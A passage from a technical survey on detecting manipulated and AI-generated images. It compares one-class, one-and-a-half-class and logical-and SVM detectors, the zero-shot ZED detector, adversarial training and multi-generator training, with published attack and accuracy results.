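where the $x_i$ are the $n$ pristine training images and $K$ is the RBF kernel. This is the two-class score with every label set to +1 and the constant $b$ equal to $-\rho$. Since $\rho$ is positive here, $b$ is negative, which is the condition that Mendes Júnior and colleagues gave for a bounded acceptance region.

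The designer chooses $\nu$, which limits how many training images may fall outside the boundary. Each image outside has the largest allowed weight, $1/(\nu n)$. Because the weights add up to 1, at most $\nu n$ images can be outside. With $\nu = 0.05$ and 1,000 training images, the classifier rejects at most 50 of them.

The other setting, $\gamma$, matters more. For two pristine points 5 apart, $\gamma = 1$ makes the kernel so narrow that the points do not affect each other. Each has weight 0.5, so the sum is 0.5 at each point and lower almost everywhere else. If both points must be accepted, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the acceptance region shrinks to practically the two points themselves, so a narrow kernel rejects nearly every new photograph. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the sum is 0.89 at each point and 0.94 halfway between them. The region becomes a nearly round patch with the two points on its edge,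 so a wide kernel accepts space that contains no examples.

One-class classifiers tend to make more errors than two-class ones when nobody attacks them, because they are trained without manipulated examples. A median-filtered photograph of a smooth wall, for example, may lie well inside the region that the classifier accepts as pristine, because training included no filtered photographs that would have moved the boundary inwards.

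### The one-and-a-half-class design

In their 2015 paper, Biggio and colleagues combined both kinds of classifier to get the accuracy of one and the closed boundary of the other. Three classifiers score the same feature vector $x$:

- a two-class classifier gives $d_1(x)$
- a one-class classifier trained on pristine examples gives $d_2(x)$
- a one-class classifier trained on manipulated examples gives $d_3(x)$

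A fourth classifier, the combiner, makes the decision. It is a one-class SVM whose input is the vector of three scores, $\mathbf{d}(x) = (d_1(x), d_2(x), d_3(x))$, and its own score is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\gamma_f \lVert \mathbf{d}(x_i) - \mathbf{d}(x) \rVert^2\right) - \rho_f.$$

It learns from pristine examples only, so it accepts an image whose three scores resemble the scores that pristine images usually get.

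This closes the acceptance region in the three-dimensional space of scores, but not necessarily in feature space. If all three first-level classifiers are RBF-kernel SVMs, each score approaches its own constant far from the training data, so $\mathbf{d}(x)$ approaches a fixed vector $(b_1, b_2, b_3)$. If the combiner accepts that vector, it accepts all sufficiently distant points. Normally $b_2$ should prevent this, since it is the lowest score the pristine one-class SVM can give, but only if the combiner's decision depends on $d_2$.

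### Spam and malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues tested the design on spam and malware detection. For spam, they took the first 5,000 emails of a public collection and recorded which of 500 selected words each one contained. For malware, they took 2,000 PDF files and counted how often each of 114 structural keywords appeared in each file. They trained on half of each set, tested on the other half, and repeated this five times. They measured the average share of malicious items the detector caught while flagging at most 1% of legitimate ones.

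Attackers could change a limited number of words in an email or add a limited number of keywords to a PDF. One attacker knew the whole detector. Another trained a substitute detector on a sample a fifth as large as the real training set, using labels from the real detector.

Before any attack, the two-class SVM and the combined detector caught nearly all the spam, while the one-class SVMs caught very little. The test was hard for the one-class SVMs because it used 500 features and allowed very few false alarms. As the attacker changed more words, the two-class SVM's detection rate dropped sharply, while the combined detector's fell more slowly. The same happened with the PDF files, where even the one-class SVMs caught more than the two-class SVM once the attacker had added enough keywords.

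The attack was aimed at the combined detector itself, with a gradient that runs through the combiner and all three classifiers beneath it:

$$\nabla f(x) = -2\gamma_f \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma_f \lVert \mathbf{d}(x) - \mathbf{d}(x_i)\rVert^2} \big(\mathbf{d}(x) - \mathbf{d}(x_i)\big)^{\mathsf T}\, \frac{\partial \mathbf{d}}{\partial x}.$$

However, the exponential makes this gradient almost zero when a malicious sample's scores are far from those of legitimate samples. A search that starts there may stall, as it did on the flat neural network in the 2013 PDF experiments. Biggio and colleagues suggest running the search from several starting points for this kind of problem. Some of the slower decline may still come from failed searches rather than greater distances.

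### Tests on photographs

Barni and colleagues built a one-and-a-half-class (1.5C) detector for each of three manipulations: enlarging an image by a factor of 1.3, median filtering, and a form of adaptive histogram equalization. Each detector consisted of four SVMs. The first three used the SPAM features and training photographs already described. The fourth, the combiner, used photographs not used for the other three: 300 for choosing its settings, 700 for training and 997 for testing.

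When choosing the settings of the one-class SVMs, they counted a missed detection as four times as serious as a false alarm, and as nine times as serious for the combiner. This should give a small pristine region and a large manipulated one. It also means manipulated images influenced the one-class classifiers after all, through the choice of settings.

Without attacks, the 1.5C detectors had an AUC of 0.99 for all three manipulations, compared with 1 for the two-class SVMs. The pristine one-class SVMs reached 0.96 for resizing, 0.99 for median filtering and 0.95 for histogram equalization.

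#### Attacks on the two-class SVM

Barni and colleagues attacked the two-class SVM alone, using 100 manipulated images for each task, and then tested the other classifiers on the attacked images. The two-class SVM misclassified all of these images, but the 1.5C detector classified them all correctly.

| Manipulation | Accepted by the pristine one-class SVM | Rejected by the manipulated one-class SVM | Accepted by the 1.5C detector |
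|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Median filtering | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Histogram equalization | 20% | 12% | 0% |

The two-class SVM labelled all of the attacked images pristine, but the first column of percentages shows that at least 80% of them lay outside the boundary drawn around pristine photographs. The attack had therefore not made them resemble camera originals.

The next column shows that the manipulated one-class SVM still recognised 92%, 97% and 88% of the attacked images as manipulated. An image in an unexplored region should lie outside both the pristine and the manipulated enclosures, so unexplored regions can account for at most 8%, 3% and 12% of the attacked images. Most of the attacked images apparently crossed the two-class boundary while staying near the manipulated examples.

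Two features of the experiment limit what this result shows. Barni and colleagues deliberately made the manipulated region large, so it may contain a lot of empty space. Their attack also stopped as soon as it crossed the boundary, so it did not push the images any further. Still, these figures are more consistent with a boundary that runs too close to the manipulated class than with images moving into remote, empty space.

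#### Attacks on the 1.5C detector

An attacker with perfect knowledge would attack the detector actually in use. Barni and colleagues did this too, and all 100 images got through in all three tasks. The gain from the extra classifiers is the additional distortion, given here as MSE and as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which higher values mean smaller changes. For brightness values from 0 to 255,

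$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

| Manipulation | MSE, two-class | MSE, 1.5C | PSNR, two-class | PSNR, 1.5C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 58.1 dB | 55.8 dB |
| Median filtering | 0.22 | 0.60 | 54.7 dB | 50.3 dB |
| Histogram equalization | 0.27 | 0.43 | 53.8 dB | 51.8 dB |

The MSE rose by a factor of 1.7 for resizing, 2.7 for median filtering and 1.6 for histogram equalization. These factors are calculated from the paper's reported averages, though its text describes the increases differently. The share of altered pixels also rose, from 15.1% to 25.1% for median filtering and by less for the other two.

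The gain is between 2 and 4.4 dB in PSNR. Changing every pixel by one brightness level gives a PSNR of 48.1 dB. All six attacks changed the images less than that, so the changes remain invisible to the eye.

Most of the images that fooled the 1.5C detector did not fool its one-class parts. The pristine one-class SVM accepted only 1% of the resized images, 20% of the median-filtered ones and 23% of the equalized ones. Barni and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded mainly because it fooled the two-class SVM by a wide margin. This is odd because the detector was designed so that an attacker would have to fool every part.

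The combiner's $\nu$ was $2^{-10}$, the smallest value on the grid. With 700 training images, this allows at most $700/1024 \approx 0.7$ of an image outside the boundary, so the combiner had to accept every training image, including any with unusual scores.

### Tighter thresholds and a stronger attack

Lorch and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better attack and a range of thresholds. They cut 512×512-pixel patches from 999 RAISE photographs, used a SPAM recipe with 50 features, and attacked 100 patches per detector. They report the square root of the MSE, which they call L2 distortion. Unlike the L2 distance defined earlier, it does not grow with image size.

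Barni and colleagues used the attack of Chen and colleagues, which estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and rescoring the image. The exact gradient is no use because it is zero nearly everywhere. The recipe rounds pixel differences before counting them, so a tiny change to a pixel usually alters no count.

Lorch and colleagues got round this by computing the score with the real, rounded features and the gradient with a smooth version of the rounding, in which each group of pixels counts partly towards several patterns. The attack takes up to 1,000 steps within a distortion limit. It lowers the limit by 0.5% after a successful step and raises it by the same percentage after a failed one, so it keeps searching for a smaller change after it has fooled the detector.

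For resizing, this lowered the average distortion from 0.207 to 0.193 against the two-class SVM and from 0.244 to 0.224 against the 1.5C detector. The persistence seems to matter more than the gradient, because when Lorch and colleagues put their gradient into the older attack, the distortion against the 1.5C detector rose to 0.281.

#### The reversal

An attacker may want to move an image some distance past the boundary, and a cautious analyst may require a higher score than usual before calling an image pristine. Lorch and colleagues represented both cases with a safety margin, set as a percentile of the scores of genuine validation images. At the 25th percentile, an attacked image must score at least as high as a quarter of those images. An analyst who used that minimum score as the threshold would reject a quarter of all genuine images. The next table gives the distortion for resizing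 and includes a third detector, which Lorch and colleagues designed.

| Safety margin | Two-class SVM | 1.5C | Logical-and |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.224 | 0.264 |
| 1st percentile | 0.282 | 0.236 | 0.280 |
| 25th percentile | 0.304 | 0.268 | 0.306 |
| 50th percentile | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.343 |
| 75th percentile | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.407 |
| 90th percentile | 0.355 | 0.329 | 0.476 |

With no margin, the 1.5C detector is harder to attack than the plain two-class SVM, as Barni and colleagues found, but at all other margins the two-class SVM is harder to attack. The same reversal occurs with the older attack.

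The jump from 0.193 to 0.282 in the two-class column probably explains much of the original result. The two classes are well separated, so the two-class SVM's boundary lies within a wide gap, and an attacker has to cross only part of that gap. Moving the threshold to the edge of the genuine images rejects 1% of them and forces the attacker to cross nearly the whole gap. This adjustment gained more than adding the three one-class SVMs did. The comparison at zero margin was between a boundary in the middle of the gap and one close to the genuine images.

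The percentages of fooled components also differ from those in the earlier study. With no margin, 77% of the images that evaded the 1.5C detector were outside the manipulated enclosure, and 19% were inside the pristine one. At least 58% were therefore outside both, in what one could fairly call unexplored space. Barni and colleagues had found at most 9% there for the same manipulation and target. The two studies used different features, patch sizes and settings, so whether an attacked image counts as lying in unexplored space evidently depends a lot on how one draws the enclosures.

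#### Three faults in the combiner

Lorch and colleagues traced the weakness of the 1.5C detector to its combiner. One fault is that the combiner compares raw scores, which can differ greatly in scale among the three classifiers. In their detector of Gaussian blur, the one-class scores were almost a hundred times smaller than the two-class score. Suppose genuine images vary by about 1 in $d_1$ and by about 0.01 in $d_2$. An image that is ten times the usual variation away in $d_2$ is then only 0.1 away in the combiner's distance, which is small compared with the usual variation in $d_1$. The one-class scores therefore have almost no effect on the combiner's output, and the 1.5C detector was about as easy to attack as the two-class SVM.

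The acceptance region is also too large because it can include unexplored parts of the score space, which is the problem this component was supposed to remove. The designer chooses settings that accept as many genuine images as possible and reject known manipulated ones, so the region can extend into any part of the space that contains neither. In the resizing detector, it included points that all three first-level classifiers classified as manipulated.

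The third fault is that the region is roughly an ellipsoid, with the highest final score at its centre. An image that gets unusually high pristine scores from all three first-level classifiers lies off-centre and may be rejected. An attacker can get a high final score with only moderate first-level scores, which takes less distortion than getting very high scores from all three classifiers.

#### The logical-and repair

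Their replacement for the combiner accepts an image only if all three scores are on the right side of their own thresholds. To let a gradient attack work on it, they used a smooth version,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{3} \sigma\big(s_i\,(d_i' - t_i)\big) \ge b,$$

where $d_i'$ is the rescaled score, $t_i$ its threshold, and $\sigma$ a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The sign of $s_i$ depends on whether pristine images score high or low on classifier $i$, and its size sets how sharp the step is. If one score is clearly on the wrong side, its factor drops towards 0 and takes the whole product with it.

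This detector required more distortion than the original 1.5C design at every margin. With a margin at the 1st percentile, 99% of the successful attack images had fooled the pristine one-class SVM and 98% had fooled the manipulated one, so an attacker generally had to satisfy every part of the detector.

The logical-and detector's advantage over the plain two-class SVM is less clear. With no margin it is well ahead, at 0.264 against 0.193, but the two-class boundary then lies in the middle of the gap. The two are nearly equal at the 1st percentile (0.280 and 0.282) and at the 25th (0.306 and 0.304), with standard deviations of about 0.07 or more. From the 50th percentile the logical-and detector is ahead again, but no analyst could use such a threshold, since it rejects half of all genuine photographs. The result does matter for an attacker who needs a large margin for another reason, such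 as making the attack survive later compression or transfer from a substitute.

The defense worked less well for median filtering because the pristine one-class SVM didn't fit the genuine images well enough. It was only 95% accurate, so the thresholds had to be loose enough to accept genuine images that the SVM rejected. With no margin and at the 1st percentile, the logical-and detector was easier to attack than the two-class SVM.

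#### Neural networks for comparison

Lorch and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, EfficientNet-B0, on the same patches. It made no errors on unattacked test images in any of the three tasks. Fooling it on resized images required a distortion of 0.041 with no margin and 0.072 at the 90th percentile, while 0.024 was enough for median filtering.

With no margin, evading the two-class SVM took nearly five times as much distortion as evading the network, and evading the logical-and detector took over six times as much. Most of the logical-and detector's advantage over the network comes from using SPAM features and an SVM, and only a small part comes from enclosing the pristine class.

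Barni and colleagues found the network weaker than the two-class SVM for resizing and median filtering, where attacks on it produced a lower average MSE (0.055 and 0.094), but stronger for histogram equalization, where the MSE was higher (0.347). They attacked only as many patches of each image as they needed to change the overall verdict. Neither study built a 1.5C detector from neural networks, although both propose it.

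### Genuine images outside the boundary

A detector that rejects images unlike its training data will also reject pristine photographs that are unlike that data. Barni and colleagues checked this for their resizing detectors by compressing the test images as JPEG files. None of the detectors had been trained on compressed images, but compression reduced the accuracy of the pristine one-class SVM much more than that of the two-class SVM. At quality 95 (light compression), the one-class SVM's accuracy was 82%, compared with 98% for the two-class SVM. At quality 85, the figures were 71% and 90%.

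The 1.5C detector performed about as well as the two-class SVM, at 97% and 88%. With random noise it did better than the SVM, scoring 93% at the lowest noise level and 83% at the highest, compared with 87% and 74%. Combining the classifiers therefore avoids most of the performance loss of a one-class classifier under mild processing. However, evidence from Lorch and colleagues suggests this may be partly because the combiner gives the one-class scores little weight.

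These accuracies are averaged over genuine and resized images, so they do not separate false alarms from missed detections. The images all come from one collection of photographs, so the results do not measure the false alarms that a new camera could cause. Retraining on photographs from the new camera would correct those false alarms, but only after the detector had begun to raise them.

### Detectors trained on real images alone

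Enclosing the genuine class has a second attraction for detecting generated images. New generators appear constantly, and a two-class detector trained on the output of old ones may miss images from new ones. A detector trained only on photographs would not depend on any generator.

*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) builds such a detector, called ZED, from a lossless image compressor. The compressor's neural networks, trained on photographs, predict a probability for every possible value of each pixel, based mainly on a lower-resolution version of the image. The higher the probability they assign to a pixel's actual value, the fewer bits the pixel takes to store.

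ZED compares the actual cost with the expected cost. If $P(k)$ is the predicted probability that a pixel has value $k$, and $x$ is its real value, the gap for that pixel is

$$-\log P(x) \;-\; \Big(-\sum_k P(k) \log P(k)\Big).$$

Averaging over all pixels gives the gap $D$ for the image. The subtraction is necessary because a photograph of a crowd takes more bits to encode than one of a clear sky, whether or not the images are genuine.

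In a simplified example, pixels have only two values, A and B, and the networks always give them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The expected code length is 0.47 bits per pixel. If B occurs 10% of the time, the actual code length is the same and $D$ is 0. If a generator produces B 30% of the time, the actual code length rises to 1.10 bits and $D$ is 0.63. If it never produces B, the actual code length falls to 0.15 bits and $D$ is −0.32.

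Cozzolino and colleagues expected only positive gaps, but images from one generator, GLIDE, had negative ones. On one set of GLIDE images, a one-sided threshold gave an AUC of 0.23, and using the absolute value of the gap raised this to 0.89. The one-sided rule accepts everything below its threshold, however abnormal, so the region it accepts is a half-space in one dimension. Using the absolute value bounds that region on both sides.

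Closing the region around the pristine class does not always improve detection. On a set of faces from the generator DDPM, the same change lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.25. The generated faces mostly had gaps nearer to zero than the real ones, so the enclosure was centred in the wrong place. Although training used no generated images, the choice between these statistics relied on experiments with them.

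The best version of ZED uses the absolute difference between the gaps at two resolutions. Its AUC averaged 0.90 over 30 test sets, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 for the two best detectors trained on both classes. Its results were also more consistent. Its lowest AUC was 0.65, while the better of the other two detectors fell to about 0.50 on one set. On DALL·E 3 images paired with RAISE photographs, ZED's AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.61 and 0.36 for the other two.

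Results depended considerably on which real images the compressor was trained on. Training on Open Images worked well when the genuine test images came from LAION, a web collection, and badly when they came from ImageNet. Training on COCO together with JPEG copies gave the best and most uniform results. Cozzolino and colleagues also warn that the method may be unreliable for photographs that are heavily compressed or resized, as web images usually are. The one-class SVMs had the same weakness.

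The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes other detectors that take a similar approach using super-resolution models trained only on photographs. These models typically restore a shrunken photograph more faithfully than a shrunken generated image. The approach needs a powerful model trained only on real images. Large general-purpose models would otherwise be suitable, but their training data may include generated images, in which case such images would no longer be unlike the data they were trained on.

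These experiments measure how well a detector works on images from new generators, not how well it resists a forger. ZED reduces an entire image to one or two numbers. In the two-value example, a forger could bring $D$ back to 0 by turning enough B pixels into A pixels anywhere in the image. The set of images with a normal gap is vast and must include many that look nothing like photographs. As with the combiner, a region that is closed in the space of scores is still open in image space. The three reconstruction-based detectors that Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer evaded in 2026 also relied on a single measured error, which imperceptible changes were enough to shift.

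### Attacks adapted to the defence

How much a test of any such defence shows depends on the strength of the attack. In *Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks*, Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) reported an apparent large success for the 1.5C idea with neural networks. They classified network traffic, arranged as 64×64 arrays, as pristine or malicious. One standard gradient attack fooled their two-class network 99% of the time and their combined detector 0% of the time.

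Unlike the 1.5C design, the combined detector ends in an ordinary two-class classifier, so nothing forces its acceptance region to be closed. This final classifier is a small network trained on both classes. It takes 2,752 numbers as input, of which 1,728 come from inside the two-class network and 512 from each of two autoencoders, one trained on pristine traffic and one on malicious traffic. The autoencoders contribute only their compressed codes, not the usual one-class signal, which is the error they make in rebuilding an input. The detector's high accuracy on unattacked traffic, which a 2022 version of the paper gives as 100% on both data sets, does not depend on any enclosure.

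The 0% in the headline comparison should also be interpreted with caution. Nowroozi and colleagues describe an attacker with perfect knowledge, but say they ran the attacks on the combined detector "in a black-box setting". They used default settings for several attacks because these were enough to fool the two-class network. They do not describe adapting the attacks to the new architecture.

Even so, on one of the two data sets, the L-BFGS attack fooled the combined detector 40% of the time and the Carlini and Wagner attack about 30%. On the other, three attacks succeeded about 20% of the time. Nowroozi and colleagues consider the system secure as long as fewer than half the attacks succeed, which is a lenient standard for malicious traffic because an attacker can send it repeatedly.

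Other attacks failed completely, even with large distortions. Barni and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this one, assumed that a targeted attack with perfect knowledge always succeeds eventually. If so, a complete failure at large distortion suggests that the search got stuck. The result therefore shows that these attacks, as configured, did not beat the detector, but not how far an input has to move to evade detection.

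The paper also dismisses the earlier SVM-based detector, claiming that it "completely breaks against noise addition". Barni and colleagues measured an accuracy of 83% to 93% under noise, which does not support this claim, at least at the low noise levels they tried.

Attacks that do take account of the defence have a long record of success. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten of the published methods they examined for recognising attacked images. They added the detection method to the quantity that the attack optimises, so that the attack searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detection method. Lorch and colleagues followed the same principle when they made their logical-and rule smooth, and they attacked its logarithm because the rule itself was too steep to guide a search.

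Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to be sceptical of detectors that are claimed to be very robust. Suppose a classifier can reject inputs, and no change of size up to $\epsilon$ can make it accept a wrong answer. Tramèr proved that one can convert it into a classifier that never rejects inputs and withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$. The conversion may take an impractical amount of computation, but a claim of very high robustness for a detector still implies a nearly as strong claim for an ordinary classifier, and researchers have found such robustness extremely hard to achieve in ordinary classifiers.

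The construction carries over to a detector that only has to stop forgeries. Suppose its acceptance region $A$ contains every genuine photograph, and no manipulated image can enter $A$ with a change of $\epsilon$ or less. If we enlarge the region to include every point within $\epsilon/2$ of $A$, a genuine photograph can change by $\epsilon/2 $ and still pass, while a manipulated image that changes by $\epsilon/2$ still fails. If the changed image were within $\epsilon/2$ of some point in $A$, the manipulated image before this change would have been within $\epsilon$ of that point, which contradicts the assumption.

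So if a forger must move an image by more than $\epsilon$ to evade a tight enclosure, some detector with a looser boundary requires a move of more than $\epsilon/2$ and still accepts genuine photographs after changes of up to $\epsilon/2$. Enclosing the pristine class can at most double the distance a forger must move an image, or quadruple the MSE, relative to the best two-class boundary. Actual two-class detectors may be much easier to evade than that best boundary, and training them on different data is one way to reduce the gap.

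## Experiments that widen the training data

Designers have tried four ways to widen the coverage of two-class detectors. They add images altered by known attacks to the training data, compute new attacks while the detector trains, collect fakes from more generators, or make artificial images and label them "not pristine". The results depend heavily on whether the test images are ordinary edited photographs, fakes from new sources, or attacks computed against the retrained detector.

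### Adding the most damaging attacks

Most cameras and phones save photographs as JPEG files. A forger has to save the picture again after editing it, so it has usually been JPEG-compressed twice. JPEG splits an image into 8×8 blocks, describes each block by a set of coefficients and rounds them, more coarsely at lower quality settings. Rounding twice with different step sizes leaves gaps and peaks in the histograms of the coefficients. Detecting double compression can therefore reveal many kinds of editing, unless the editing destroys these traces.

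In *Higher-Order, Adversary-Aware, Double JPEG-Detection via Selected Training on Attacked Samples*, Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2017) built a detector of double JPEG compression from an SVM and 960 features, of which 686 were the SPAM features and 274 described the JPEG coefficients. The pristine class consisted of photographs compressed once, at quality 85, and the manipulated class consisted of photographs compressed first at a lower quality and then at 85. They also tested the detector on images they had edited or attacked in one of 17 ways.

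The detector perfectly separated singly compressed images from doubly compressed ones, but many kinds of editing defeated it. For images reduced in size, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An anti-forensic method by Stamm and colleagues, which hides compression traces with a median filter and added noise, lowered the AUC to 0.43.

It is impossible to train on every possible attack, so the 2017 experiment used the ones that did the most damage. A 2016 paper by Barni, Chen and Tondi had a firmer basis for this idea. It is possible to work out the best attack if a detector uses only the histograms of coefficients and the attacker may change each pixel only by a limited amount. An SVM trained on that attack also resisted other attacks of the same type. The 2017 experiment used 960 features of different kinds, for which the best attack is unknown, so it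 selected attacks by measuring the damage they did. It added two sets of 4,800 images to the 7,000 doubly compressed training images. One set had been through bicubic resizing, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, and the other had been treated with Stamm's method. A last version added another 4,800 images resized by the cruder nearest-neighbour method, which only copies existing pixels. The table gives the AUC for some of the test operations.

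| Operation on the test images | No attacks in training | Bicubic resizing and Stamm's method added | Nearest-neighbour resizing also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double compression only | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stamm's method | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Bicubic resizing | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Bicubic rotation | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Median filtering | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mirroring | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
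| Nearest-neighbour resizing | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Nearest-neighbour rotation | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Histogram equalization | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Protection extended well beyond the attacks in the training set, mostly to operations that resemble them. For example, Stamm's method includes a median filter, and bicubic rotation averages neighbouring pixels as bicubic resizing does. Nearest-neighbour operations do not average, and they remained the weak point until the training set included one of them, which also helped against the other. Mirroring fits this pattern less well because it neither filters nor averages. Histogram equalization, which the original detector handled almost perfectly, became harder to detect.

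The gains were smaller on images unlike the training data. None of the attacked training images had a first compression at quality 80, because including them slightly reduced performance. On images compressed at quality 80 and then 85, the final detector's AUC was 0.83 for bicubic resizing and 0.79 for denoising. When about 70% of the test photographs came from a different collection, its AUC for plain double compression fell from 0.99 to 0.92. Barni and colleagues consider this difference small, but it means that the detector ranks a pristine image and a doubly compressed one in the wrong order 8% of the time instead of 1%.

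The resized images probably got past the detector because they landed close to pristine images in feature space, not in distant empty space. The original training set held at least five times as many manipulated images as pristine ones. In the earlier narrow-kernel example, such an imbalance gives empty space a clearly negative score, so the detector would label images there as manipulated. If real detectors follow that rule even roughly, they would have caught resized images that landed there. Landing near pristine images is plausible because resizing shifts the grid of 8×8 blocks, which hides the first compression.

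All 17 operations are fixed procedures. The experiment did not include an attacker who computes a new attack against the retrained detector. It measured only AUC, not false alarms at a chosen threshold.

### Computing attacks during training

Adversarial training addresses the attacker who adapts. If the forger alters only manipulated images, the designer looks for the detector weights $\theta$ that solve

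$$\min_\theta \left[\;\sum_{i\,:\,\text{pristine}} \ell\big({+1}, f_\theta(x_i)\big) \;+ \sum_{i\,:\,\text{manipulated}}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\, \ell\big({-1}, f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is a smooth measure of error, $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\epsilon$ is its largest allowed size. The inner maximum is the forger's problem and the outer minimum is the designer's. Training alternates between them. It takes a batch of manipulated images, moves each one a few gradient steps towards the pristine side, pulls it back whenever the change exceeds $\epsilon$, and adjusts the weights so that the detector labels the altered images correctly. It then attacks the adjusted detector, and so on. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

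The method lowers accuracy on images that have not been attacked, and the earlier example with a sturdy and a fragile measurement shows by how much. Without attacks, the best linear detector makes about 4 errors in 100 million images, but a change of 0.116 is enough for an average manipulated image to evade it. Suppose the forger can make a change of 0.2, enough to turn a typical manipulated value of the fragile measurement into a typical pristine one. The linear detector that solves the min-max problem then gives the fragile measurement about 3 times the weight of the sturdy one, down from about 62 times. It misses roughly 2.5% of attacked images and wrongly flags roughly 2.5% of pristine ones. As before, more training data cannot lower either figure.

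Adversarial training also lowers ordinary image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks with normally trained ones. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel, the adversarially trained networks classify between 26% and 64% of attacked images correctly. They classify between 50% and 84% of unaltered images correctly, compared with a reference of 93.6% for normal training. Part of this loss remains when the two networks have the same architecture. The loss is smallest on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5, where one network classifies 87.3% of attacked images and 95.5% of unaltered images correctly.

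These networks recognise objects, and an object's shape is a sturdy cue. Detectors of generated images may have no comparable cue. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) applied adversarial training to two detectors that rely on how well a diffusion model can rebuild an image. (A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise step by step.) Training collapsed for one of them, DIRE. Its accuracy under attack stayed near zero for every generator, at every tested size of change and number of attack steps, and its accuracy on unattacked images fell considerably. The other, LaRE², became modestly robust, more so for some generators such as FLUX. The standard recipe thus failed to find a robust version of DIRE, though one may still exist.

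Adversarial training covers only the changes that the inner search can make. A forger who exceeds $\epsilon$, or rotates the image instead of adjusting pixel values, produces images that the training did not cover. If the inner search is weak, the detector may also learn to resist only that search and remain vulnerable to a stronger one.

### "Real" as the default label

Images from new generators can evade a detector without any attack. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) examined the detector by Wang and colleagues that Carlini and Farid had attacked. All the fake images in the detector's training data came from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator. Ojha and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy separately on real and fake images.

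| Test generator | Type | Real images labelled real | Fakes labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided | Diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E (open version) | Autoregressive | 99.6% | 4.9% |

For the last three generators, the average accuracy is close to 50% because the detector labelled nearly every image real, not because it was guessing. GANs leave a repeating pattern in the high frequencies of an image that diffusion models do not. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the detector learned only to look for this pattern, which was enough to reduce the training error without learning what real photographs have in common. "Real" became what they call a "sink" class for anything without the pattern.

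Labeling every unfamiliar image as real is convenient for honest users, since the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of real images in every row. But it is the wrong default for security, because any unfamiliar forgery also passes as real.

However, the fakes from diffusion models lay among the real images rather than in empty space. When Ojha and colleagues plotted the detector's internal features in two dimensions, the ProGAN images formed a tight cluster, and the diffusion images shared a looser one with the real images. Such plots distort distances, but if this one is roughly right, enclosing the real class in that feature space would not have kept the diffusion images out, because the detector had discarded the information that could have separated them from real images.

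Choosing the best threshold separately for each of 19 test sets, which requires knowing the right answers, raised the average accuracy from 64.7% to only 76.3%. Ojha and colleagues reached 84.3% by leaving the weights of the pretrained network CLIP unchanged and giving each image the label of its nearest neighbours among ProGAN fakes and real photographs. When they instead trained all of CLIP's weights on the same images, accuracy was 60.6%, lower than that of Wang's smaller network.

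Which images a classifier fails on depends on its training set. A network trained on diffusion images recognised those well but did poorly at ranking GAN images. Adding more images from a single generator is therefore unlikely to fix this failure.

### Adding thousands of generators

A detector that has to recognise many generators cannot rely on a pattern specific to one of them. *D³* (2024) retrained several detectors on 1, 2, 4 and 8 generators and tested them on 12 others. The paper's proposed method improved with each increase. Some older detectors fitted the training generators very well but still did worse on the unseen ones.

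Park and Owens (2024) extended the test in *Community Forensics* by downloading 4,763 image generators from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, many of them variants of Stable Diffusion, and adding 19 generators of other types for training. In all, they collected 2.7 million generated images. They also set aside 21 generators for testing, including commercial ones such as Midjourney and DALL·E 3.

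In their most informative experiment, they kept the training set at 100,000 images and varied only the number of generators that made the fakes, from 3 to 3,333, with ten random selections for each number. Performance on unseen generators rose steadily and began to flatten beyond about 1,000 training generators. All the training generators were latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the image, yet detection improved for GANs too. Variants of one generator evidently differ enough in their processing and subject matter to keep a detector from relying on a single trace.

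The number of images mattered less than the number of generators. Performance began to level off at about 27,000 images whether they came from 1,000 random generators or the 10 most popular ones, and the 1,000 generators gave better results at every size. The variety of generator types also mattered. Training on the 19 hand-picked generators, which included GANs and other designs, gave about the same results on commercial generators as training on the thousands of diffusion models, with fewer than half as many images. Combining the two sets worked best.

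The next table compares five detectors on the 21 unseen generators. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, and its best value is 1. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the threshold.

| Training data | Generators in training | Average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.537 | 51.3% |
| Ojha and colleagues (unchanged CLIP features) | 1 | 0.592 | 54.0% |
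| GenImage | 8 | 0.912 | 81.8% |
| RED140 | 140 | 0.764 | 56.2% |
| Community Forensics | 4,782 | 0.987 | 89.2% |

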